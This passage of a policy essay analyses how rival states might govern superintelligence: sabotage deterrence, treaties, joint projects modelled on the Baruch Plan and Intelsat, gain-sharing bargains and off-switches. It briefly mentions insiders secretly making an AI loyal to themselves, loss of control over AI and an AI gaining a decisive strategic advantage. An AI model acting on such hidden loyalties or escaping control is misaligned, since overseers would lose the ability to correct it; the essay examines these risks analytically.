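A strike on American data centres would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not do it.

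Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They still think it possible, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A conflict over Taiwan could also remove this reluctance, since attacking a data centre would be a smaller step once the two countries were already fighting.

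The leading state would also have to decide whether to give way. Delaney thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about gaining dominance, and that China would probably offer to restrain its own AI in return. But an American president might see concessions as weakness, or think China was bluffing.

Multiplying Delaney's first two figures gives a 42 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by six months or more. Even if such a delay counts as a failed bid, which is generous to MAIM, that is well short of two-thirds. For 42 per cent to satisfy the detection condition, the harm to the United States from being stopped would have to be at least 1.4 times the value it placed on dominance. A leading state that accepted these numbers would probably take the chance, though it might move more slowly or hide more of its work.

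Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even then, because the leader would have to divert money from research to defences, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that much of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, since rivals would consider sabotage even if no one had named the practice. They have a point, but a doctrine can still add to the danger if it leads generals to prepare for attacks they would not otherwise have planned.

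### Protecting projects instead

Some RAND researchers recommend making AI projects harder to sabotage, which is the opposite of what MAIM recommends. A nervous government has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

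In his RAND plan, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single advance lets one state dominate the rest. If so, MAIM solves a problem that will not arise. But if a single advance could bring dominance, resilience would protect the leader's project just when other states most needed to stop it. Mazarr's plan looks better than MAIM as a way to avoid war, but it does little to prevent dominance, since it also calls for the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind.

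### Sabotage as the enforcement behind a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. But a threat of sabotage may also fail without a treaty, because it needs much of what a treaty provides.

MIRI argues that the original proposal is circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to get inspectors in, but a state cannot make the threat credible without the information inspectors would provide. A treaty avoids this if both sides admit inspectors from the start. It can also move the red line to something outsiders can count, and MIRI suggests the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A state could then respond to an undeclared data centre years before anyone had to judge whether the AI inside was dangerous.

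An earlier line improves the odds of detection even if the spies get no better. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden project. They will probably miss a project that needs only one year to gain a decisive advantage, but they have a 74 per cent chance of finding one that needs six years (1 − 0.8⁶), which passes the two-thirds test.

Harsher punishment would be another way to pass it. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement to punish any defector by more than it gained. L would then exceed G in the formula, and the chance of detection needed would fall below one-half. Manheim also hopes that a future superintelligence created by a defection would learn from the agreement how to remedy that defection. That relies on the cheater building an AI that would act against its maker. For governments,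 a punishment worse than the loss of world dominance would have to be close to a major war. Few would believe that threat, so early detection is a sounder basis for a treaty.

Sabotage would suit a treaty only as a late step. A party that found chips missing or an unexplained building would first demand an inspection, which would clear up many false alarms. If the other side refused, the parties could shut down some of its declared computers through the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, and use sabotage only after that. The treaty would have to state in advance that such a response was not an act of war, as the MIRI draft does. Every party would also have to leave its data centres within reach of the others, including the leader, whose AI would be best at defending its own.

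That last condition is the hardest to meet. If the leader could block sabotage while its own attacks still worked, it could enforce the limits on everyone else and ignore them itself. The treaty would then help entrench its lead.

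## Could several states control advanced AI together?

Joint control would put the most advanced AI systems under several governments. A state could not use these systems to dominate the others if it needed their permission to run them. The United States proposed similar control of the atomic bomb in 1946, when no other country had one, but the proposal failed.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Atomic Archive reproduces his speech as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The arrangement would have made cheating easy to recognise, because if only the authority could enrich uranium, any enrichment by others would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

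Baruch adapted his plan from an American committee's report, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the report's plan would have spread atomic plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the authority collapsed. Baruch also wanted to spread the plants, but warned that a country that seized one might build a bomb in 12 months, compared with several years if it started from nothing. But a country that seized a data centre running a powerful AI model could start using the model the same day.

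The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on atomic weapons, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| Later steps | The authority takes control, then the United States gives up its bombs and know-how | UN committees share information and oversee compliance |
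| Punishing violators | No country has a veto | The Security Council veto applies |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the sequence of steps the United States proposed as a hidden veto, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources at the start and the United States could have walked away later without having given up much. The Soviet sequence put the risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether Stalin was building his own.

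Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have abandoned it. Many Americans had also lost interest in sharing control. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in 1949. Baruch thought the United States could insist on its terms because "we've got it and they haven't". Washington also wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while its own soldiers were going home, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history.

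The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, so a fairer sequence of steps might not have saved it. The sequence still matters for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A plan that required China to stop training AI before giving it any say over American AI would repeat Baruch's mistake.

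### Five designs for AI

Current proposals differ most in how much power they would take from the leading state.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Who holds the weights | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine democracies, then any country that buys in | Members, by share of ownership, with 52% for the US | The founders, in encrypted pieces | Benefits if they give up frontier training, exclusion from AI trade if not |
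| Joint US-China laboratory | The US and China | No voting rule proposed | Each country gets its own version | No rule proposed |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | All states that sign | Member states together | The consortium | A ban on building advanced AI |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, under the host country's laws | One or more companies | They can buy shares or build their own AI |
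| International compute body | Ideally all leading AI states | An executive, with members able to stop it | The body, at a few monitored sites | Loss of access to AI and chips, then force in extreme cases |

### The satellite organisation that Forethought would copy

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. Members put in capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat's early history because satellites, like AI, mattered for both business and power.

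Countries' voting shares depended on how much they used the system, so the United States began with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement.

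Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, and its members renegotiated the terms as promised, capping the American vote at 40 per cent from 1973. That is encouraging for a plan that would start with American control and share more of it later. But Intelsat's founders expected in 1964 that the American lead in satellites would shrink, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to accept such terms if its lead in AI grows. If AI speeds up AI research, the time to renegotiate would come when the United States had the least need to keep its promise.

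### What 52 per cent of the votes would allow

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five share intelligence, and the other four help make advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but the plan excludes it as a founder to make China more likely to join.

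The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. This would speed up AI, but it might also give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved it and checks showed that the model could not automate much AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and Huawei's Horinger data centre would need about 72 days at full theoretical speed to reach it.

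The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that follow the rules would share 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. Most decisions would need more than half the votes, but major ones, such as the AI's goals, its deployment and the release of its weights, would need two-thirds.

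If every share carried a vote, the rules would work like this:

| Who votes yes | Share | Ordinary decision | Major decision, two-thirds of votes | Major decision, if two-thirds of founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The US and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Just passes | Passes |
| The US and later investors with 15% | 67% | Passes | Just passes | Fails |
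| Everyone except the US | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last column matters most, but Forethought's two versions of the plan differ on it. The main proposal requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, so the United States could replace reluctant allies with friendlier investors.

Shares without votes could also allow the United States to take major decisions alone under the draft treaty. If at least 22 per cent of shares had no vote and the project counted only the rest, the United States would hold at least two-thirds of the votes (52 ÷ 78). That many shares could lack votes if companies bought nearly all of the 23 per cent, or in the early years before anyone had bought it.

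Even with the six-founder rule, the other members could only stop the United States from doing certain things. They could never outvote it, and because enforcement counts as a major decision, the United States could block any penalty against itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as deliberate. Other countries would influence a few decisions and the United States would run everything else, which should make the plan faster and easier for Washington to accept. Forethought also says that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI".

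### Who could walk off with the model?

The limits on American power would mean little if the United States could take the model and ignore the votes. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the project's computing power outside the United States and giving all the founders access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the weights would stay encrypted until six founders agreed to unlock them.

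Cryptographers already know how to split a key this way. They encode it in a curve that can be worked out from any six of its points, while five give no information about the key. Each founder gets one point. The American government could then steal the encrypted file without being able to read it.

A running model is harder to protect, because the chips need the weights in a form they can use. Soldiers who seized a data centre might not need the other founders' pieces. Confidential computing would help only if it could withstand attacks by the government that controlled the building. Splitting the project's compute in half would not create a balance either, since most of the world's other AI chips are also in the United States.

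A stronger partner can quickly abandon a joint project. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that Congress cut Britain off in 1946, once the bomb had worked. Britain tested its own bomb six years later, but a country shut out of an intelligence explosion might have no time to catch up.

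### A joint laboratory with China

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes including America's main rival from the start. The two governments would merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and fund the joint lab so well that no competitor could keep up. The lab would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so neither country would have to give up the benefits of AI.

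A simple promise to share models would not be credible, since each country could hide its best one. Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it remains the best in the world. But each country would still need to know that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory.

The chips would be harder to share than the model. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to split the compute used for running AI roughly equally. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, dividing both countries' chips equally would mean moving the equivalent of 7 million H100s to China, but American policy is to keep advanced chips out of China. The governments could make the transfer in stages, or direct new production to China until the two countries had equal amounts of compute.

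### A single consortium, or a company that anyone can buy into

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits. Of the five designs, this is the closest to Baruch's authority. It would make inspectors' work easier in the same way, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, but it also raises the same problem of who gives up what first.

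Bostrom would rather adapt existing companies. Governments, funds and individuals around the world, including in China, could buy shares in whichever company was building AGI. He notes that a purely American government project would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people. Share ownership is also very unequal, but he roughly estimates that it is less unequal than such a project would be.

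Buying shares would not necessarily bring control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, which have 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. The host government could also block products, restrict exports or shut down development, whatever the shareholders wanted. Sharing income without sharing control is a separate kind of off-ramp.

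Bostrom argues that American law protects property better than treaties, because Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, while the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. But his own example shows the limits of compensation. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. Money would likewise be a poor substitute for a country's share of control over superintelligence.

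### Several hands on the off-switch

One proposed international body would concentrate most frontier computing at a few sites. Member governments with perhaps 30 per cent of the votes could shut down dangerous computing remotely, so a powerful state could not protect its project by winning over the majority. If remote shutdown failed, a single state could destroy a site with missiles as a last resort. The body itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence.

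This design restrains the strongest member more than Forethought's does, because the others would not need its vote to act. But a low threshold is easy to abuse. A group with 30 per cent could threaten to switch off computers that hospitals and power companies rely on unless it got its way.

Bostrom describes a similar switch that works in reverse. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Cutting the cable would then stop the machines instead of disabling the switch. The host could still try to replace the device that checks the messages, so the chips would need to be designed not to run without it.

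The compute body would also allot chips partly by population. The United States has most of the world's AI compute but only about 4 per cent of its people, so even a compromise between those two shares would be a very large US concession.

### Would a coalition without China make the race worse?

Forethought's coalition would pool chips, money and talent to increase its lead, which would give China more reason to fear being dominated. China could join later, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on offer, it could not block a major decision alone. It would also have to give up its frontier training and trust a project led by its rival.

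Forethought proposes to make staying out of a joint project less frightening by offering benefits to countries that stop frontier training. They would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This might satisfy a country with no hope of building AGI, but China could not be sure that members would keep their promise once they had AGI. The Soviet Union refused a similar bargain in 1946 and went on to build its own atomic bomb.

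Intelsat's Soviet competitor stayed small, but the Soviet Union had little need for its own network because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. China has much stronger reasons to build its own AI, so a coalition without China would probably intensify the race unless the coalition accepted limits on its own lead.

### One project could become a world government

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the project could be dangerous if it succeeds. The project's board would decide what goals its AI pursued. If an intelligence explosion followed, that AI could give the project a decisive strategic advantage, and the board would then choose whether anyone else kept any power. They do not think this is certain, but they argue that the project should be designed to be fit for governing in case it happens.

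They favour a coalition of democracies with an expiry date and fixed votes, because if votes followed population, a country might use AI to create vast numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone. Forethought's draft treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but has no provision for what happens if the members cannot agree on one. If the old rules continued, the United States could keep its 52 per cent by refusing every alternative. An expiry date would restrain the United States only if the project's authority and its access to the weights ended on that date.

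MacAskill and Hadshar also think a coalition is less likely to turn into a dictatorship. They suppose that any one leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to seize control. If *n* leaders have to conspire, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ:

- one leader: 20 per cent
- two leaders: 4 per cent
- four leaders: 0.16 per cent

This assumes that each leader's intentions are independent of the others', which is doubtful. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that made all of them willing to suspend the rules, adding more leaders could not bring the risk below 5 per cent. One reader of the note argued that political movements cross borders and could capture several democracies at once. The reader would prefer many separate centres of power to one well-designed project.

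The calculation also includes only heads of government. Staff at the company that trained the AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves, and Forethought's rule against loyalty to any person or country would help only if outsiders could test the AI for such loyalty. Secrecy makes testing harder, and it can exclude even senior officials. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, as vice-president, knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. A joint US-China laboratory would let the two rivals check each other's engineers, but each government could still use its own version of the AI against its own people.

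### Secrets and slow decisions

A project with staff from many countries would be hard to protect from spies. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between American and Chinese researchers, because the purpose is to keep the two countries level. But researchers could carry methods home to a secret project, where those methods would be more dangerous than in a laboratory that both countries could watch.

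Oppenheimer's committee faced this problem and decided to control uranium instead of knowledge, because nobody can make a bomb from knowledge alone. Chips could play the same role for AI. But by the 1950s, Summerscales notes, prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected, so controlling every mine was no longer practical. Better algorithms could likewise make chip controls impractical.

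Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could keep up with private companies, and Forethought worries that bureaucratic mistakes could cause a loss of control over AI. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously and still reached global coverage in five years, so shared ownership need not be slow. But a private American company ran the network from day to day, an arrangement Forethought would copy. Intelsat's speed is weaker evidence for an AI project whose members share more of the decisions.

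Setting up the project would also take time. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law that began the process to a signed agreement, which Forethought considers fast. Talks that began now and moved as quickly would finish in December 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers. Bostrom's model could start sooner because it uses existing companies and laws, but for the same reason it would change the least about who is in control.

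### When would the strongest member be bound?

- **Intelsat for AGI** would restrain the United States on major decisions if six founders had to approve them and it could not run the AI without their keys. It would also have to apply the ban on frontier training to its own companies and secret government projects.
- **A joint laboratory** would restrain both countries if they had similar numbers of chips and could each verify that the other had no better laboratory. Both would also need a working copy of the model, so that neither lost everything if the partnership ended.
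- **A multinational consortium** would work if every leading AI state joined and no member could take over its data centres. Otherwise the country hosting the computers could become the real owner.
- **Open global investment** would restrain the host only if other countries held shares with real voting power, and also held data centres or keys that the host could not replace. Court-ordered compensation would not be enough.
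- **An international compute body** would restrain its strongest member if the off-switches worked on that member's territory against its will. The member would also have to hold too few chips outside the system to continue alone.

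## Could rivals agree in advance to divide the gains, and keep their word?

Two governments that don't know which of them will win the AI race could agree now that the winner will share the gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but nobody will sell one afterwards. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, suggests a bargain of this kind in which two leading nations agree not to race to AGI and to split the economic gains.

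### Why both sides could prefer a bargain

Suppose the winner of the race takes all the gains, and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the laggard 20 per cent. Each side values a share s of the gains at √s, so half the gains are worth about 0.71 and all of them 1. The first part of the gains matters most because it makes a helpless country secure.

Racing is worth 0.8 to the leader (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0), so it accepts any guaranteed share s for which √s ≥ 0.8, or at least 64 per cent. Racing is worth 0.2 to the laggard, so it accepts any deal for which √(1 − s) ≥ 0.2, which leaves it at least 4 per cent. Any division that gives the leader between 64 and 96 per cent is therefore better for both than racing.

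| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard lets it have | Room for a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 32 points |
| 95% | 90% | 99.8% | 9.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

Once everyone knows who has won, the winner has no selfish reason to share.

If the two sides split the bargaining range equally, the leader gets 80 per cent of the gains and the laggard 20 per cent. Each would then be guaranteed the share it could expect on average from racing. Both would also have much less reason to race, since winning would no longer change what either received.

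Whether rivals would agree to a split depends on how much they dislike risk. In Forethought's example, the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country cares about the order of magnitude it ends up with. A country with an even chance of winning would then accept a guaranteed 100 units, and both countries would accept an equal split unless one had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. If they disliked risk less and valued resources by their square root, the leader would refuse an equal split once its chance passed 71 per cent. If they valued resources in strict proportion to their size, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would demand 80 per cent of the gains and the laggard 20, and neither would benefit from a deal. A government that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival would have even less interest in one.

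The two sides also need compatible estimates of their odds. If each thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, each would demand 64 per cent of the gains, and no division could satisfy both. A shared fear of disaster would help. Suppose the race had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that left nothing to divide, a 72 per cent chance of the leader winning and an 18 per cent chance of its rival winning. The leader would then accept as little as 52 per cent, provided the deal removed the danger.

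Waiting tends to shrink the room for a bargain. Suppose news over the next year will move the leader's chance of winning from 80 per cent to either 95 or 65, with equal probability. The room would then be either 9.5 or 45.5 points, an average of 27.5, compared with 32 today. Forethought proves the same result for its own example. It finds that the side ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but the laggard can offer enough to make settling early worthwhile for both.

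### The argument for waiting

Officials who signed such a deal in 2027 would be dividing resources whose uses they could hardly imagine. Forethought compares early deals with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people didn't understand what the vouchers might be worth and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold them to a small group of insiders for trivial sums. A government could similarly give up its country's share for far too little, and might never be able to reverse the deal.

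*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) suggests several protections, including a cap on the share of future resources that a deal can commit, and a clause that cancels the deal if a future AI model that the parties agreed on judges that it was badly conceived. In the discussion of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further and asks whether the parties could agree only on general principles and leave wiser people to settle the terms later. Another reader, Michael Dickens, would rather the parties agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that it is safe.

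A cap looks like the best of these protections, because a small deal provides much of the insurance of a full one. Suppose the rivals in the example divide only a tenth of the gains, 80 to 20, and the winner keeps the rest. The laggard's prospects improve from 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.45 if they divide everything. The leader's improve from 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.89. Dividing a tenth of the gains therefore gives the laggard about two-fifths of the benefit of the full deal and the leader about half. If the leader wins, it also has less reason to break its promise, because it owes 2 per cent of the gains instead of 20.

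An expiry date also limits mistakes, but it has a bigger drawback. If one side has pulled ahead by the time the deal expires, the new terms will reflect its lead, and the other side will lose the deal's protection just when it needs it. Forethought warns that both sides might start racing for a stronger position as the date approaches.

### Paying before anyone has won

All these bargains face the commitment problem, since a winner strong enough to take everything is also strong enough to stop paying. The simplest answer is to pay in advance, but a country can't put wealth that doesn't exist yet into escrow. In Forethought's example, each country starts with 10 units, so even one that handed over everything would cover only a thousandth of the eventual prize.

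Chips are better payment than money because they produce part of the future gains. They also improve the laggard's bargaining position. If a shipment raised its chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent, the smallest share of the gains it would accept in later talks would rise from 4 to 9 per cent. But the laggard might take the chips and keep racing.

Governments could make concessions like this today, but that would go against American policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva that year, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

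### Owning part of the rival's companies

Each country could instead hold shares in the other's AI companies. If each held a 20 per cent stake, the loser would have a claim on a fifth of the winning companies' profits, and the payments would grow with the gains. The countries would not have to negotiate a new transfer after the race.

But shares are only worth what the host country's courts and government allow. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. Mutual holdings give some protection at first, since each side can answer a seizure with one of its own. That protection disappears when one country's companies fall far behind, because the winner's shares in them are no longer worth protecting. The winning government could also move the gains out of the companies through taxes, or by running the best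 AI itself.

Cross-ownership between the United States and China is only an idea, and policy is moving away from it. Since 2025, US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies.

### Keeping new computers within the rival's reach

Another approach is to prevent either country from winning outright. Forethought suggests that the two could grow in proportion to each other, with each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, so that they make many small promises instead of one enormous one. If a deal has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a country can expect about 20 years of benefits from keeping it. It has a reason to cheat only if cheating is worth more than those benefits, so the arrangement fails if a single violation can bring dominance.

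Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a decade of slower development, tries to rule out such a violation through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, describes two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. If troops were sent to seize a data centre, its staff would probably destroy the chips before they arrived. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

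The threat has to be strong because the plan lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times as fast in 2033 as it would have before the deal, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors would have to notice a violation, and governments respond to it, within that time.

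Forethought worries most that the victim might choose not to respond. Nuclear deterrence discourages a country from striking first, but here the victim's fear of losing its own data centres would discourage it from punishing a cheat. Full enforcement would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

The mechanism would restrain the laggard more reliably than the leader. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps some older computers in storage, out of the other's reach. The United States has 80 per cent of those and China has 8 per cent. If China punished an American violation and the United States retaliated, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The United States would improve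 its relative position by carrying out the same threat.

Kokotajlo replies that destruction ought to hurt the country that carries it out, so that governments don't threaten it over tariffs, and that a country would still go through with it if it expected to be conquered. That may be right for an obvious bid for dominance. He accepts that a country might not go through with it in a less clear case, such as an American president announcing that superintelligence was now safe and going ahead while other governments were only half convinced.

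The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that stage. It also warns that China could deliberately destroy everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. In reply, a member of the plan's team invited proposals for a better structure and argued that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. The hardware locks and foreign data centres are still ideas, and the plan's team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

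### AI systems that carry out the treaty

Governments may eventually run much of their administration, industry and armed forces through AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building those agents to follow orders unless an order would violate a particular treaty. It lists enforcing promises to share benefits over time as one of the problems this could solve. If the winning state's treasury ran on such agents, they would refuse an order to stop the payments it had promised its rivals by treaty.

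For this to work, the loser would have to know that the agents were built this way, that they were in charge, and that the winner couldn't retrain them or give the job to people. Forethought makes a similar point about a stronger version, in which each side gives an AI the power to damage its own country if that country breaks the deal. Inspectors would then have to check the AI's design instead of the government's behaviour, and cheating could be just as hard to see there. Forethought also considers an AI-controlled military force that both countries would build to punish violations. As with other joint projects, it would be hard to stop one member from taking it over.

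These devices are the most speculative. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describe even the simpler idea of AI that obeys ordinary law as only "plausibly desirable". Forethought is on balance hopeful that some mix of methods could get great powers to keep a deal, but admits that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to trust.

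### How long arms agreements have lasted

| Agreement | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 1994 to 2009 | Its 15-year term ran out |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired without a successor |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 to 2018 with the United States taking part | A new American president withdrew |

START I, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, ended on schedule, and New START replaced it 14 months later. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. After Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine, the treaty was a "hollow shell" (Atlantic Council, 2026).

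The governments knew well in advance that the treaty would expire. About three years before the deadline, a Hoover Institution essay warned that they might "fritter away" the time left for negotiating, and they did. In September 2025, Moscow offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. Breaking Defense (2026), citing Russian state media, reported that Washington never formally answered. Kingston Reif, a former Pentagon official quoted in PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*, said that without the treaty each side might plan for the worst or add weapons to gain bargaining power. Forethought expects the same behaviour when a deal on AI nears its end.

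The Iran deal is a closer parallel to sharing the gains from AI, because the stronger side promised a continuing benefit. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges, and in return other countries lifted sanctions. Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. It had made its largest concessions at the start, while the United States could restore sanctions with a signature. A laggard that gave up frontier training in return for a future share of American profits would be in Iran's position.

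The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) is more encouraging, noting that strategic arms control survived every crisis and change of leader for more than five decades. But the practice lasted because the two countries kept negotiating new treaties, and they did so as nuclear equals, each able to destroy the other. A country that had lost an AI race would have much less to bargain with in the next round of talks.

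The record suggests that a treaty between well-matched rivals can last about 15 years, and that a deal that depends on one government's goodwill can end at the next election. A promise to share the gains permanently is far more ambitious than either. The parties could make such a promise more likely to last by requiring both sides' agreement to end it, and by matching each concession from the state that is behind with a payment that the state that is ahead could not take back.

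## What can countries other than the United States and China do?

The United States leads in AI partly because other countries sell it things it cannot yet make itself. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory the chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals used in chipmaking. If these middle powers attached conditions to their supplies, they might restrain a leader that refused to sign a treaty. So far they have mostly supported the US lead instead, by helping Washington keep chipmaking machines away from China.

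### What they could withhold

Nobody has tried most of these embargoes on the United States, so the times in the table are rough.

| Supply | When withholding it would hurt | Time to replace it | Likely American retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Months if ASML stopped repairs, a year or more if it only stopped sales | Many years | Cutting off parts and software that ASML needs |
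| Taiwanese chips | Weeks to months | Several years | Less protection against China |
| Korean memory | Months | Two to four years, less for the share an American firm could make | Tariffs, fewer troops in Korea |
| Japanese materials | Months, once stocks ran out | One to several years | Tariffs, less military support |
| Sites and power for data centres | At once | Weeks for a small share, about two years for a large new site | No new chips or model updates |
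| Alliances and markets | At once for sales, more slowly for bases | Years for bases | Tariffs, loss of access to American AI |

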